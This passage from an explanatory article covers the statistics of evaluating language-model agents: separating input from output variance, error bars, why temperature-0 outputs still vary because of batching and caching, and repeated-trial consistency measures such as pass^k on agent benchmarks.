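Like pass^k, splitting the variance between inputs and outputs requires repeated trials. Two trials per input give a rough estimate. If an input passes with probability p, its two trials disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single trial. Half the share of inputs with one pass and one failure therefore estimates the variance due to output randomness. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem for this purpose.

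Repeats also help when the benchmark is the target. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the research behind NIST's summary, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the average over the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the average over all similar questions. If a company has exactly 100 standard jobs for an agent and cares only about those, the choice of inputs adds no uncertainty. Only the output part remains, divided by the total number of trials, which is why the last column of the table never changes. The usual error bar is too wide for this purpose. In Zhou and colleagues' data, an interval from pooled runs was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

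Even on a fixed benchmark, a few repeats may be enough. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) considered 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each, where the target is the average over all 4,400 runs. If the five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives exactly the right score, but an evaluator who runs each task only once can't know that they agree. So they used 1,100 runs to cover every task once and repeat 220 tasks chosen at random. If few of the repeated pairs disagree, the interval can be narrow. In 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs picked at random with the same guaranteed confidence level, by a median of 30.6%.

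Another reason to repeat is that new inputs can be expensive, because someone has to write the task and build a reliable check. Zhou and colleagues give the number of trials per input that makes the best use of a fixed budget:

N = √( (E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p)) × (cost of an input / cost of a trial) )

The formula gives the N that minimizes the variance of one input's average multiplied by the cost of testing that input. With the variances in the budget example, the best N is 4 if a new input costs 20 times as much as a trial. On the LeetCode problems, where output randomness mattered less, five runs would be best only if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as one generated solution. Missing the best N widens the interval only slightly. If a new problem cost roughly 7 to 9 times as much as a solution, for example, using five runs would widen the interval by 9%.

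Comparisons between two models are a different matter. When both models attempt the same inputs, a hard input lowers both scores and much of the input randomness cancels. With one trial per model on each input, the variance of the difference is

Var(p₁ − p₂) + E[p₁(1 − p₁)] + E[p₂(1 − p₂)]

where the subscripts stand for the two models. Var(p₁ − p₂) is small if they find the same inputs difficult, but the output randomness of the two models adds up. Wang measured both parts for many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that output randomness was usually the larger in such paired comparisons. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, a paired comparison with one answer per problem can typically detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. Averaging many answers per problem lowers that to between 2 and 4. A repeat that adds little to the estimate of one model's failure rate can therefore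 be valuable for deciding whether an update made the model better.

### Error bars on an average score

The correct error bar for new inputs can be computed without separating output randomness from input randomness. Miller recommends averaging the trials on each input, taking the standard deviation of those M averages, and dividing by the square root of M to get the standard error. The averages vary both because p differs between inputs and because each input's trials vary by chance, so their standard deviation includes both kinds of randomness. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

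This assumes that the inputs are independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for these groups, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same correction raised the standard error by only about 10%.

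Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much less precise a test score becomes when the inputs share a source. GSM-Symbolic contains school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. For a small Qwen model, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where models try to fix real software faults. Taking 40 tasks from two software projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Near-copies of a request fall somewhere between new inputs and repeats, and an evaluator who adds them to a test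 has to measure which they are closer to.

The usual error bars are also unreliable on small benchmarks, especially when failures are rare. In simulations from *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If one of 100 inputs fails, the usual 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about −1% to 3%, so the lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. In this example, the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

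None of these intervals accounts for errors in grading the trials, which can be large when the grader is another language model. Messing analysed three judge models' ratings of 141 responses from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including disagreements about particular responses, accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, while rerunning the same judgement would have removed less than 0.5%. If a judge is consistently too lenient, adding repeats or new inputs will not correct the resulting underestimate of the failure rate.

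### Two systems that fail 1% of the time

Suppose system A fails 1% of the time on every input, and system B always fails on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Both have m = 0.99. All of A's variance comes from the output and all of B's from the input. The chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials depends on how the evaluator spends them:

| Test | A has no failures | B has no failures |
|---|---|---|
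| 100 fresh inputs, once each | 37% | 37% |
| 10 fresh inputs, ten times each | 37% | 90% |
| 1 randomly drawn input, 100 times | 37% | 99% |

A hundred successes in a row on one input are reasonable evidence that the model is reliable on that input, but almost no evidence against B, which would pass the same test 99% of the time. Both systems are equally likely to pass a test with 100 fresh inputs, because that test measures the average failure rate, which they share.

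The average failure rate is often all that matters for predicting accidents in ordinary use. If 10,000 customers a day send unrelated requests, the shop should expect about 100 failures a day from either system, give or take about 10. It can estimate this from single trials on fresh inputs, without knowing whether its system is more like A or B.

The difference matters when requests repeat. Suppose the day's 10,000 requests consist of 100 different questions, each sent by 100 customers, and the questions change every day. Both systems still average 100 failures a day, and A's daily total will rarely differ much from that. B will have no failures on 37% of days and at least 200 on 26% of days, because each bad question fails for all 100 customers who ask it. Even an accurate average is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures on a bad day.

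Retries separate the systems too. Suppose a verifier catches every failure before it does any harm, and the model then gets one more attempt. A fails twice in a row with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so its failure rate drops to 0.01%. B fails again on the same inputs and stays at 1%. For any system, the failure rate after one checked retry is the average of (1 − p)², which equals

(1 − m)² + Var(p)

A retry cannot remove the between-input part of the variance. In the budget example, where m was 0.9 and Var(p) was 0.05, one retry would cut the failure rate from 10% to 6%. Someone who assumed the model had the same p on every input would have predicted 1%.

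An evaluator can tell A from B by rerunning the failures. A thousand fresh inputs would produce about ten failures from either system, and rerunning each one ten times would add only 100 trials. Nearly all the reruns would succeed with A, and none would with B. The original failures shouldn't count in this comparison, because the evaluator picked those inputs for having failed. The remedy for B is to find the bad inputs and either fix the cause or send such requests to a person. A has no bad inputs to find, so a retry or a better model is more likely to help.

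### Test inputs and real requests

These estimates apply to the population that the test inputs came from. If real requests come in different proportions, m changes even though the model has not. In Milletarì and Kundu's two-task example, the success rate was 35% when the harder task made up three quarters of the work, and it would be 65% if the easier task did. More attempts make the estimate for the tested mix more precise but, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

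System A's failure rate is 1% whatever the mix of inputs. System B's is 1% only if its bad inputs are as common in real use as in the test. If they make up 5% of real requests, B fails 5% of the time. A large Var(p) is therefore a sign that the estimate depends heavily on which inputs the evaluator chose. A small Var(p) doesn't rule this out, because a test that contains none of B's bad inputs will show no variance.

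A harmless-looking choice can cause a mismatch. When Qiu simulated tests that gave each software project in SWE-bench Verified an equal chance of selection, the average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on the full benchmark, where some projects have many more tasks than others. Reweighting the results by task difficulty removed most of the gap. A shop could similarly estimate the failure rate for each type of request and weight it by how often customers send that type. This works only for types that appear in the test, and only if the test requests within each type are realistic. Staff may write test requests that describe one order clearly, while a real customer mentions two orders and gets a date wrong.

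The most direct solution is to draw the test inputs from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* describes having an unreleased model write new responses to earlier conversations. Each trial then has a realistic input and a random output, as in the two-stage model. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Predicting a trend is easier than predicting a rate, and old conversations can mislead if people use the new model for different work. They are still likely to be closer to future requests than questions written for a benchmark.

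## Experiments that rerun one input to find where the variation comes from

Token sampling makes outputs vary, but several other sources of variation remain at temperature 0. To separate these sources, researchers rerun the same input and vary one factor while keeping as much else as possible fixed.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the sources of variation by where they enter an agent. In the refund example, the model may sample a different word, or its servers may do the arithmetic in a slightly different order. The harness may put different policy pages into the prompt, or time out and retry. The order database may return a different result because an employee has just edited it. A random seed, a number that makes a sequence of random draws repeatable, controls only the sampling. An evaluator can record and replay the policy pages and database results, but customers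 of a commercial model usually can't control its servers.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text

At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, but the same prompt can still produce different text because of rounding in the scores. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A model's scores come from very long sums, usually in 16-bit formats that keep only two or three digits.

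Rounding makes results vary only if the order of addition changes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues against the common explanation that the order changes because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work unpredictably. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, although the cores work in parallel. The programs that compute a model's scores almost never let the order of addition depend on which core finishes first.

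The order in which numbers are added depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy and when it is quiet. Each user controls only one of the requests that together fully determine the server's output.

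These differences are usually too small to change which token ranks first, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A small numerical change can put "butter" first, and the model then continues from a different text.

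Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested whether batching changes a model's top token. They ran a small Qwen model over 32,640 token positions twice with each sequence alone and once with sequences in batches of 32. The two solo runs agreed at every position. Batching changed the top token at 62 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of positions overall. In a separate comparison of number formats, batching changed the top token 320 times with the coarser of two 16-bit formats, 45 times with the finer one and never with 32-bit numbers.

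A test can easily miss the effect of batching. For one model, batching changed nothing on sequences of 512 tokens, but for most combinations of batch size and shorter sequence length, it changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five open models. Even if only one token in 200 changes, independently of the others, a 300-token answer has a 78% chance of containing at least one changed token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs also changes the output at temperature 0, especially for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can redirect a long chain of thought.

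Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The company then rewrote the operations that involve long sums to add in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted the approach.

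Chu and colleagues use less compute by recomputing a token only when the top two scores are close. This made Llama-3.1-8B's output fully repeatable with 18.6% of tokens recomputed, but a small reasoning model needed almost half of its tokens recomputed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model to avoid near-ties. This reduced the share of answers that changed with batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, so it does not guarantee identical output, and it lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

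Most users can't apply these fixes, because they don't run the servers. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs at temperature 0, and reports that hosted models aren't guaranteed to be deterministic.

Repeated answers can differ in substance as well as wording. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), researchers asked four models 13 times, at temperature 0, which lines of a program were faulty. The chosen lines changed at least once in 42% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of programs.

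### Caching

Servers also save time through prefix caching, which reuses stored intermediate results when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. This helps agents greatly because they resend the whole conversation at every step. But the server may have done the arithmetic for those results in a different order than it would now, which can again flip a near-tie.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of caching by sending one request at a time at temperature 0, so that neither batching nor sampling could interfere. The test used 80 multi-step tasks with tools. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations of model and software. For Qwen2.5-7B, turning caching on changed the agent's output on 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and on 82.5% with weights compressed to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. Both figures are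 averages over ten random task orders.

Compression hardly made near-ties more common, but it increased how much caching changed the gap between the top two scores. The median change was 0.16 with 4-bit weights and 0.028 with 16-bit weights. When the 4-bit weights ran through the ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the share of changed tasks fell to 33.4%. The main cause of the increase was therefore the arithmetic that the software uses for compressed weights, and other serving software may behave differently.

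Cached runs also gave identical results when the cache was back in the same state. The variation that looks random to the user comes from the server's history, which is not part of the request. The popular program llama.cpp keeps a second cache of whole conversations by default. With this cache on, 31 of 80 tasks gave different results on a second run, compared with only one when it was off.

Caching changed far more texts than outcomes. In 1,300 comparisons on school mathematics problems, the cached and uncached answers differed in correctness 20 times. Caching helped 13 times and hurt 7 times, which is consistent with no effect on average accuracy. The models solved too few of the 80 tool-use tasks to show whether caching affected success there. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that caching changed the text on 34% to 47% of mathematics prompts but barely changed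 the average score. Counting differing texts therefore greatly overstates the variation that matters for a failure estimate.

### Coding agents

A long agent run has many more points at which it can diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the resulting variation on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models, which were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on coding) and the much larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, a minimal one called nano-agent that the researchers wrote and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it. Each combination ran at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, which made 12 configurations. Each configuration ran through the benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

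The table shows six of them, with scores in percent and standard deviations in percentage points:

| Model and harness | Temperature | Average score | Lowest run | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 65.0 | 1.1 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 66.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 28.8 | 32.4 | 1.0 |
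| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 21.4 | 26.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 25.2 | 1.8 |

In each of the 12 configurations, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. A developer who ran Devstral-2 once before a change and once after it could easily see a gain of 2 or 3 points by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting a true 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those numbers apply only to these 500 tasks.

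Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread of scores in any configuration, and in some the spread was larger. This is good evidence that temperature 0 doesn't make scores stable, but weak evidence that it makes them less stable, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, the average score was also 11 points lower at temperature 0.

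The spread in average scores across repeated runs shows how much of the variance comes from differences between outputs for the same input. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. If results on different tasks are independent, that implies a within-input variance of about 0.11, half the total of 0.23. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, the share was roughly a quarter. DeepSWE solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

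Bjarnason and colleagues also located the first token where two runs of the same task differed. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and often much sooner. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0.

In one example, Qwen3-32B ran twice at temperature 0 on a task to change how Django, a web framework, loops over pages of results. The reasoning in the two runs was identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

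This doesn't show that token 94 decided the outcome. Even a small chance of a difference at each token makes long runs diverge early (at 1% per token, half of all pairs diverge within 69 tokens), and most of these divergences may be harmless. Showing that token 94 was decisive would require restarting repeatedly from each version of the token, as in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment. The token 94 result also doesn't show how much of the variation at temperature 0 comes from the servers' arithmetic and how much from tools and timing.

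### A deployed question-answering system

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) of Adobe traced differences between runs to particular steps. They studied a deployed system that answers questions about software products by searching the documentation. The model decides what to search for, how many searches to run at once and when to stop. The researchers asked 739 questions ten times each and checked whether the system retrieved the page known to contain the answer.

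It found the right page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions, in none for 30.6%, and in some but not all for the remaining 18.5%.

Finding the page is only a stand-in for a right answer, since another page may also contain the information. So Gupta and colleagues also compared the answers in pairs, with a language model judging whether two answers to the same question were equivalent. About a quarter of the pairs were not. For each of these 8,092 pairs, they looked for the first step at which the two runs differed:

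| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches (number, type or content) | 43.9% |
| Only the final text | 18.0% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| One run took more steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single difference, in 20.1% of the pairs, was the number of searches the model ran at once in the first round. When asked about usage reports for one product, the model ran four searches in one run and three in another. In 185 of the pairs that differed only in the final text, the two answers contradicted each other. For example, one answer said that a production sandbox cannot be reset, and the other said that it can, with caution.

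"Retrieval" in these results means the model's decisions about searching. The search index itself probably doesn't cause the variation, because the *Final Report* (2025) from UC Santa Cruz's OSPO found that standard retrieval libraries returned identical results every time when the seeds were fixed. Much of the variation in searches therefore probably comes from token sampling early in the run.

The method is biased towards early steps because it assigns each pair to the first difference it detects, whether or not that difference changed the answer. The shares also depend on how dissimilar two searches must be to count as different, and Gupta and colleagues didn't try other thresholds. They suggest always using the same search plan for the same question but haven't tested whether that would help. A simpler version of the system that searched only once found the right page just as often, in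 61.8% of runs, though its answers covered less of each question.

### Tools, environments and simulated users

An evaluator can rule out some causes of variation by resetting the environment. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) restores the business software its agents use to an identical state before each run, yet one model's score on a single task still ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. Data left over from earlier runs can't explain that range, but timing differences during the runs could.

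The opposite approach is to keep the agent's output fixed and repeat only the check, which shows how much of the variation comes from the verifier. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, did this with finished programs from GPT-6 Astra and others. Judging the same programs again accounted for about a third of the variance between independent runs, but this share is very uncertain because there were only three runs. Ten programs changed between correct and incorrect. Seven of them had numerical outputs close to the permitted error, and the other three each failed to run on one occasion.

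Simulated users, such as the customer in *τ-bench*, are another source of variation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed on that benchmark, changed the model that plays the customer, and found that the results were sensitive to that choice. This comparison doesn't measure how much a single simulator varies between runs.

*WatchPoint* (2026) shows how easily researchers could mistake variation from other sources for an effect of a simulated user. Its simulated user comments on a coding agent's work only after the first attempt fails, so it can't affect first attempts. Yet 11.5% of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail on the first attempt between runs with and without the user, even at temperature 0. For a second model, 12.7% of 820 tasks flipped.

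### Reproducible results can still be unreliable

Output can vary between runs and still be reliable. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment at temperature 0. Every version was fully correct, and they differed only in details like variable names and comments.

A model that gives the same output on every run can still be unreliable. If decoding is deterministic, p is either 0 or 1 on every input, so pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are all equal. This can be misleading, as a second version of Miller's true-or-false example shows. If the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, sampling gives a pass@1 of 67% and a pass^8 of about 17%. At temperature 0, both become 75% because the likelier answer is right on three quarters of the questions.

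The improvement is real for someone who sends exactly those questions, but it is much weaker evidence of an improvement for other people, who will phrase their questions differently. Deterministic decoding gives the same output each time for the same input, but even a trivial rewording is a new input and can produce a different result. The refund agent might always handle "My order is 41 days old" correctly and always fail on "I ordered this 41 days ago", and rerunning the first message a thousand times would not reveal the second failure.

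Small changes to the input alter the output at temperature 0. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o mini rose from about 0.24 with exact repeats to 0.57 with slightly changed prompts. This share doesn't measure errors, but in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), rewording also lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger than the variation between runs.

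Joshi and colleagues conclude that deterministic output should not be the default goal, because it hides failures that sampling and paraphrases would expose. They are right that judging a model by one fixed answer per question is dangerous, but that is a fault in the test. They accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, and an evaluator can have it without giving up sampling. Hydari and Iqbal explain that even a sampled run repeats exactly if the seed, the prompt and the numerical conditions are the same. With the batching fix and recorded seeds, an engineer could replay any failure and still estimate p by running the same input with many seeds.

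## Repeated trials on agent benchmarks

Researchers repeat every task in an agent benchmark to measure how much variation between runs affects performance on whole jobs. Two agents with similar average scores on current benchmarks can differ more than twofold in how many tasks they complete every time.

### τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench, the 2024 customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, has 115 tasks at an invented shop and 50 at an invented airline. In one task, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the agent can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves her the most money. The only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, and the agent's replies must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

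Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until they allowed only one outcome. Without this step, repeated trials would be misleading. If the instructions left out the payment method, for example, the simulated customer might pick a different one each time, and an agent that made no mistakes would fail some trials. Yao and colleagues also ran each shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those with few or no successes for faults.

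GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, was the agent whose score on the shop tasks fell from 61% on one trial to under 25% on eight. It passed only 35% of single trials on the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 40 of its failed shop trials and attributed 36 of the failures to the agent. In just over half of those 36, it gave a tool or the customer wrong information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision, usually by misapplying a rule, and in most of the rest it completed only part of a request.

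Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, says in its post *τ-knowledge* that frontier models now routinely pass more than 80% of single trials on the older tasks. Researchers still use the original benchmark, as in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), but its successors are harder. τ²-bench (2025) added technical support tasks for a phone company, in which the customer can also use tools. Success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a customer instead of doing everything themselves, according to *DuplexWorld* (2026). τ³-Bench added voice calls and tasks set at a bank, and corrected many of the older tasks after outside audits, according to Sierra's announcement.

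The bank tasks are the hardest. The agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant policies, and a typical task requires information from about 19 of them. When Sierra released these tasks in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%, so consistency improved proportionally more than the average score. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, but these are average scores and don't measure consistency.

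Repeating long tasks is expensive. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which has an agent build a complete customer-service agent, ran each model only once per task because of the cost. Nobody knows yet how much the quality of the result varies between attempts.

### Thinkingbox

The most detailed data on repeated trials come from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, more than 180,000 trials in all. The tasks cover an online shop, hotel bookings, car insurance, IT support at a bank, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. Li and colleagues based them on confidential support cases but invented all the names and records.

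Every trial of a task starts with the same database and the same opening message. GPT-5.4-mini simulates the user, a customer or employee who knows further facts but reveals them only when the agent asks. The simulated user runs at temperature 0.3 and the agent at 1.0 if its model accepts a temperature setting, so both sides of the conversation vary between trials.

After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one correct final state. The trial fails if any value is wrong or any change is missing or extra, but the agent can reach the correct state through any sequence of actions. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the final reply, for instance to confirm that the agent hasn't disclosed confidential information. In the other 477, an agent that makes the right changes passes even if it describes them wrongly to the user.

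In one failed trial, a newly promoted bank employee asks for write access to a system he can only read. The bank's policy treats a change of access level as a new request. The agent tried to grant the access directly, got an error because the employee already had access, and never recovered. Many failures are much harder to notice. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed trials by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed the database and ended the conversation normally. In 43%, the database contained a change that it shouldn't have.

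The table shows six of the models. The last three columns count tasks by how many of the 20 trials succeeded:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Passed all 20 | Passed 1 to 19 | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) | 358 | 67 |
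| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 38 (7.5%) | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5's pass^20 is close to 50% because the model passed 241 tasks every time. If it had the same success probability on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%.

GPT-6 Astra has a lower average success rate than GPT-5.6-sol but more than twice its pass^20, because Astra's success probabilities on individual tasks are generally much closer to 0 or 1. Astra passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and succeeded in about half the trials on the remaining 129. GPT-5.6-sol had mixed results on 358 tasks, where its success rate averaged 65%. Those tasks raise its overall average above Astra's, but a task with p = 0.65 has almost no chance of 20 successes in a row.

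The difference in averages between these two models is real for the 507 tasks, since the standard error from output randomness is less than 0.7 points. It may not hold for other business tasks, because the models' 95% intervals for new tasks overlap. The difference in perfect records, 231 tasks versus 82, is far too large to be due to chance.

A company that can identify the tasks Astra fails and give them to staff could rely on Astra for nearly half the work. Kimi-K3 is much less consistent. It solved 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 68 every time, and retries are seldom harmless when handling refunds or insurance claims.

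Part of the spread comes from the type of work. Kimi-K3 passed 82% of trials in the shop and 41% in bank IT support. Pass rates also vary between tasks within each of the five businesses, so even a separate average for each business would not predict pass^20.

The published pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate. A task passed in 19 of 20 trials adds 0.95^20, or 0.36, to the count of tasks passed every time, even though the agent failed it once. They chose this estimate because the unbiased one is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, and so barely distinguishes between weak models. That is a fair reason when comparing weak models, but the share of tasks passed in all 20 trials is a better measure of reliability. For GPT-5.6-sol, that share is 16.2%, compared with the published 22.0%.

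Claude Opus 5's published figure seems to be an exception, because it exactly equals the share of tasks with 20 successes. The plug-in formula would give that result only if the model had passed no task 17, 18 or 19 times, which is hard to believe when 160 tasks had mixed results. The published 0.6-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra therefore probably comes from comparing two different estimates. By the counts, Opus 5 leads by ten tasks, or 2 points, which is still too little to show that it would be more consistent on other tasks.

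Opus 5 probably has a failure rate of a few percent on some of the 241 tasks it passed in every trial, since an agent with a 97% chance of passing each trial has a 54% chance of passing all 20.

### Coding and everyday tasks

Coding agents are also inconsistent. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) tested them three times on each of 284 tasks written by professional engineers. The agents had to answer questions about a large program, write tests for it, or reorganize its code without changing what it does. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's harness, had a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. Across all 14 combinations of model and harness, pass^3 was between 24% and 61% lower than pass@1.

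Models with similar averages again differed in consistency. In Anthropic's harness, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 31.6%, but their pass^3 scores were 22.9% and 14.4%. The harness may also affect consistency. GPT-5.4 averaged 5.5 points higher in OpenAI's harness than in a minimal one, but its pass^3 score was almost the same in both.

The published numbers also limit the possible values of pass@3. For every 100 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 130 of 300 trials, and 88 of those successes came from the 29 tasks it passed every time. The other 43 came from tasks it passed once or twice, so there were between 21 and 43 such tasks. Its pass@3 was therefore between 51% and 72%, or about 1.7 to 2.5 times its pass^3.

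*SWE Atlas* pools the three trials of each task when calculating error bars, which makes them too narrow for comparing agents on new tasks. For GPT-5.4, the published 95% interval is about 3.3 points either side of the average. Accounting for the repeated trials of each task widens this to about 5 points, so the 1.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is not evidence that GPT-5.4 is better.

In November 2026 the developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, released ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday tasks modelled on real, anonymized requests. Koc (2026) writes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that even the best agents still fall short, and Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports that they failed nearly four tasks in ten. It also reports problems with consistency across the 53,100 runs by 12 models.

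### Why longer tasks fail more often

The simplest explanation for failures on long tasks is that an agent has more chances to go wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of this in 2025, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, so this is a constant-hazard model. If the hazard rate is λ, the probability of completing a task of length t is

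S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where h = ln 2 / λ is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose the half-life is one hour. The agent then completes 71% of half-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs tasks of about 19 minutes, and for 99% it needs tasks of less than one minute. An agent can thus be good at hour-long tasks by the usual 50% standard but dependable only on tiny ones.

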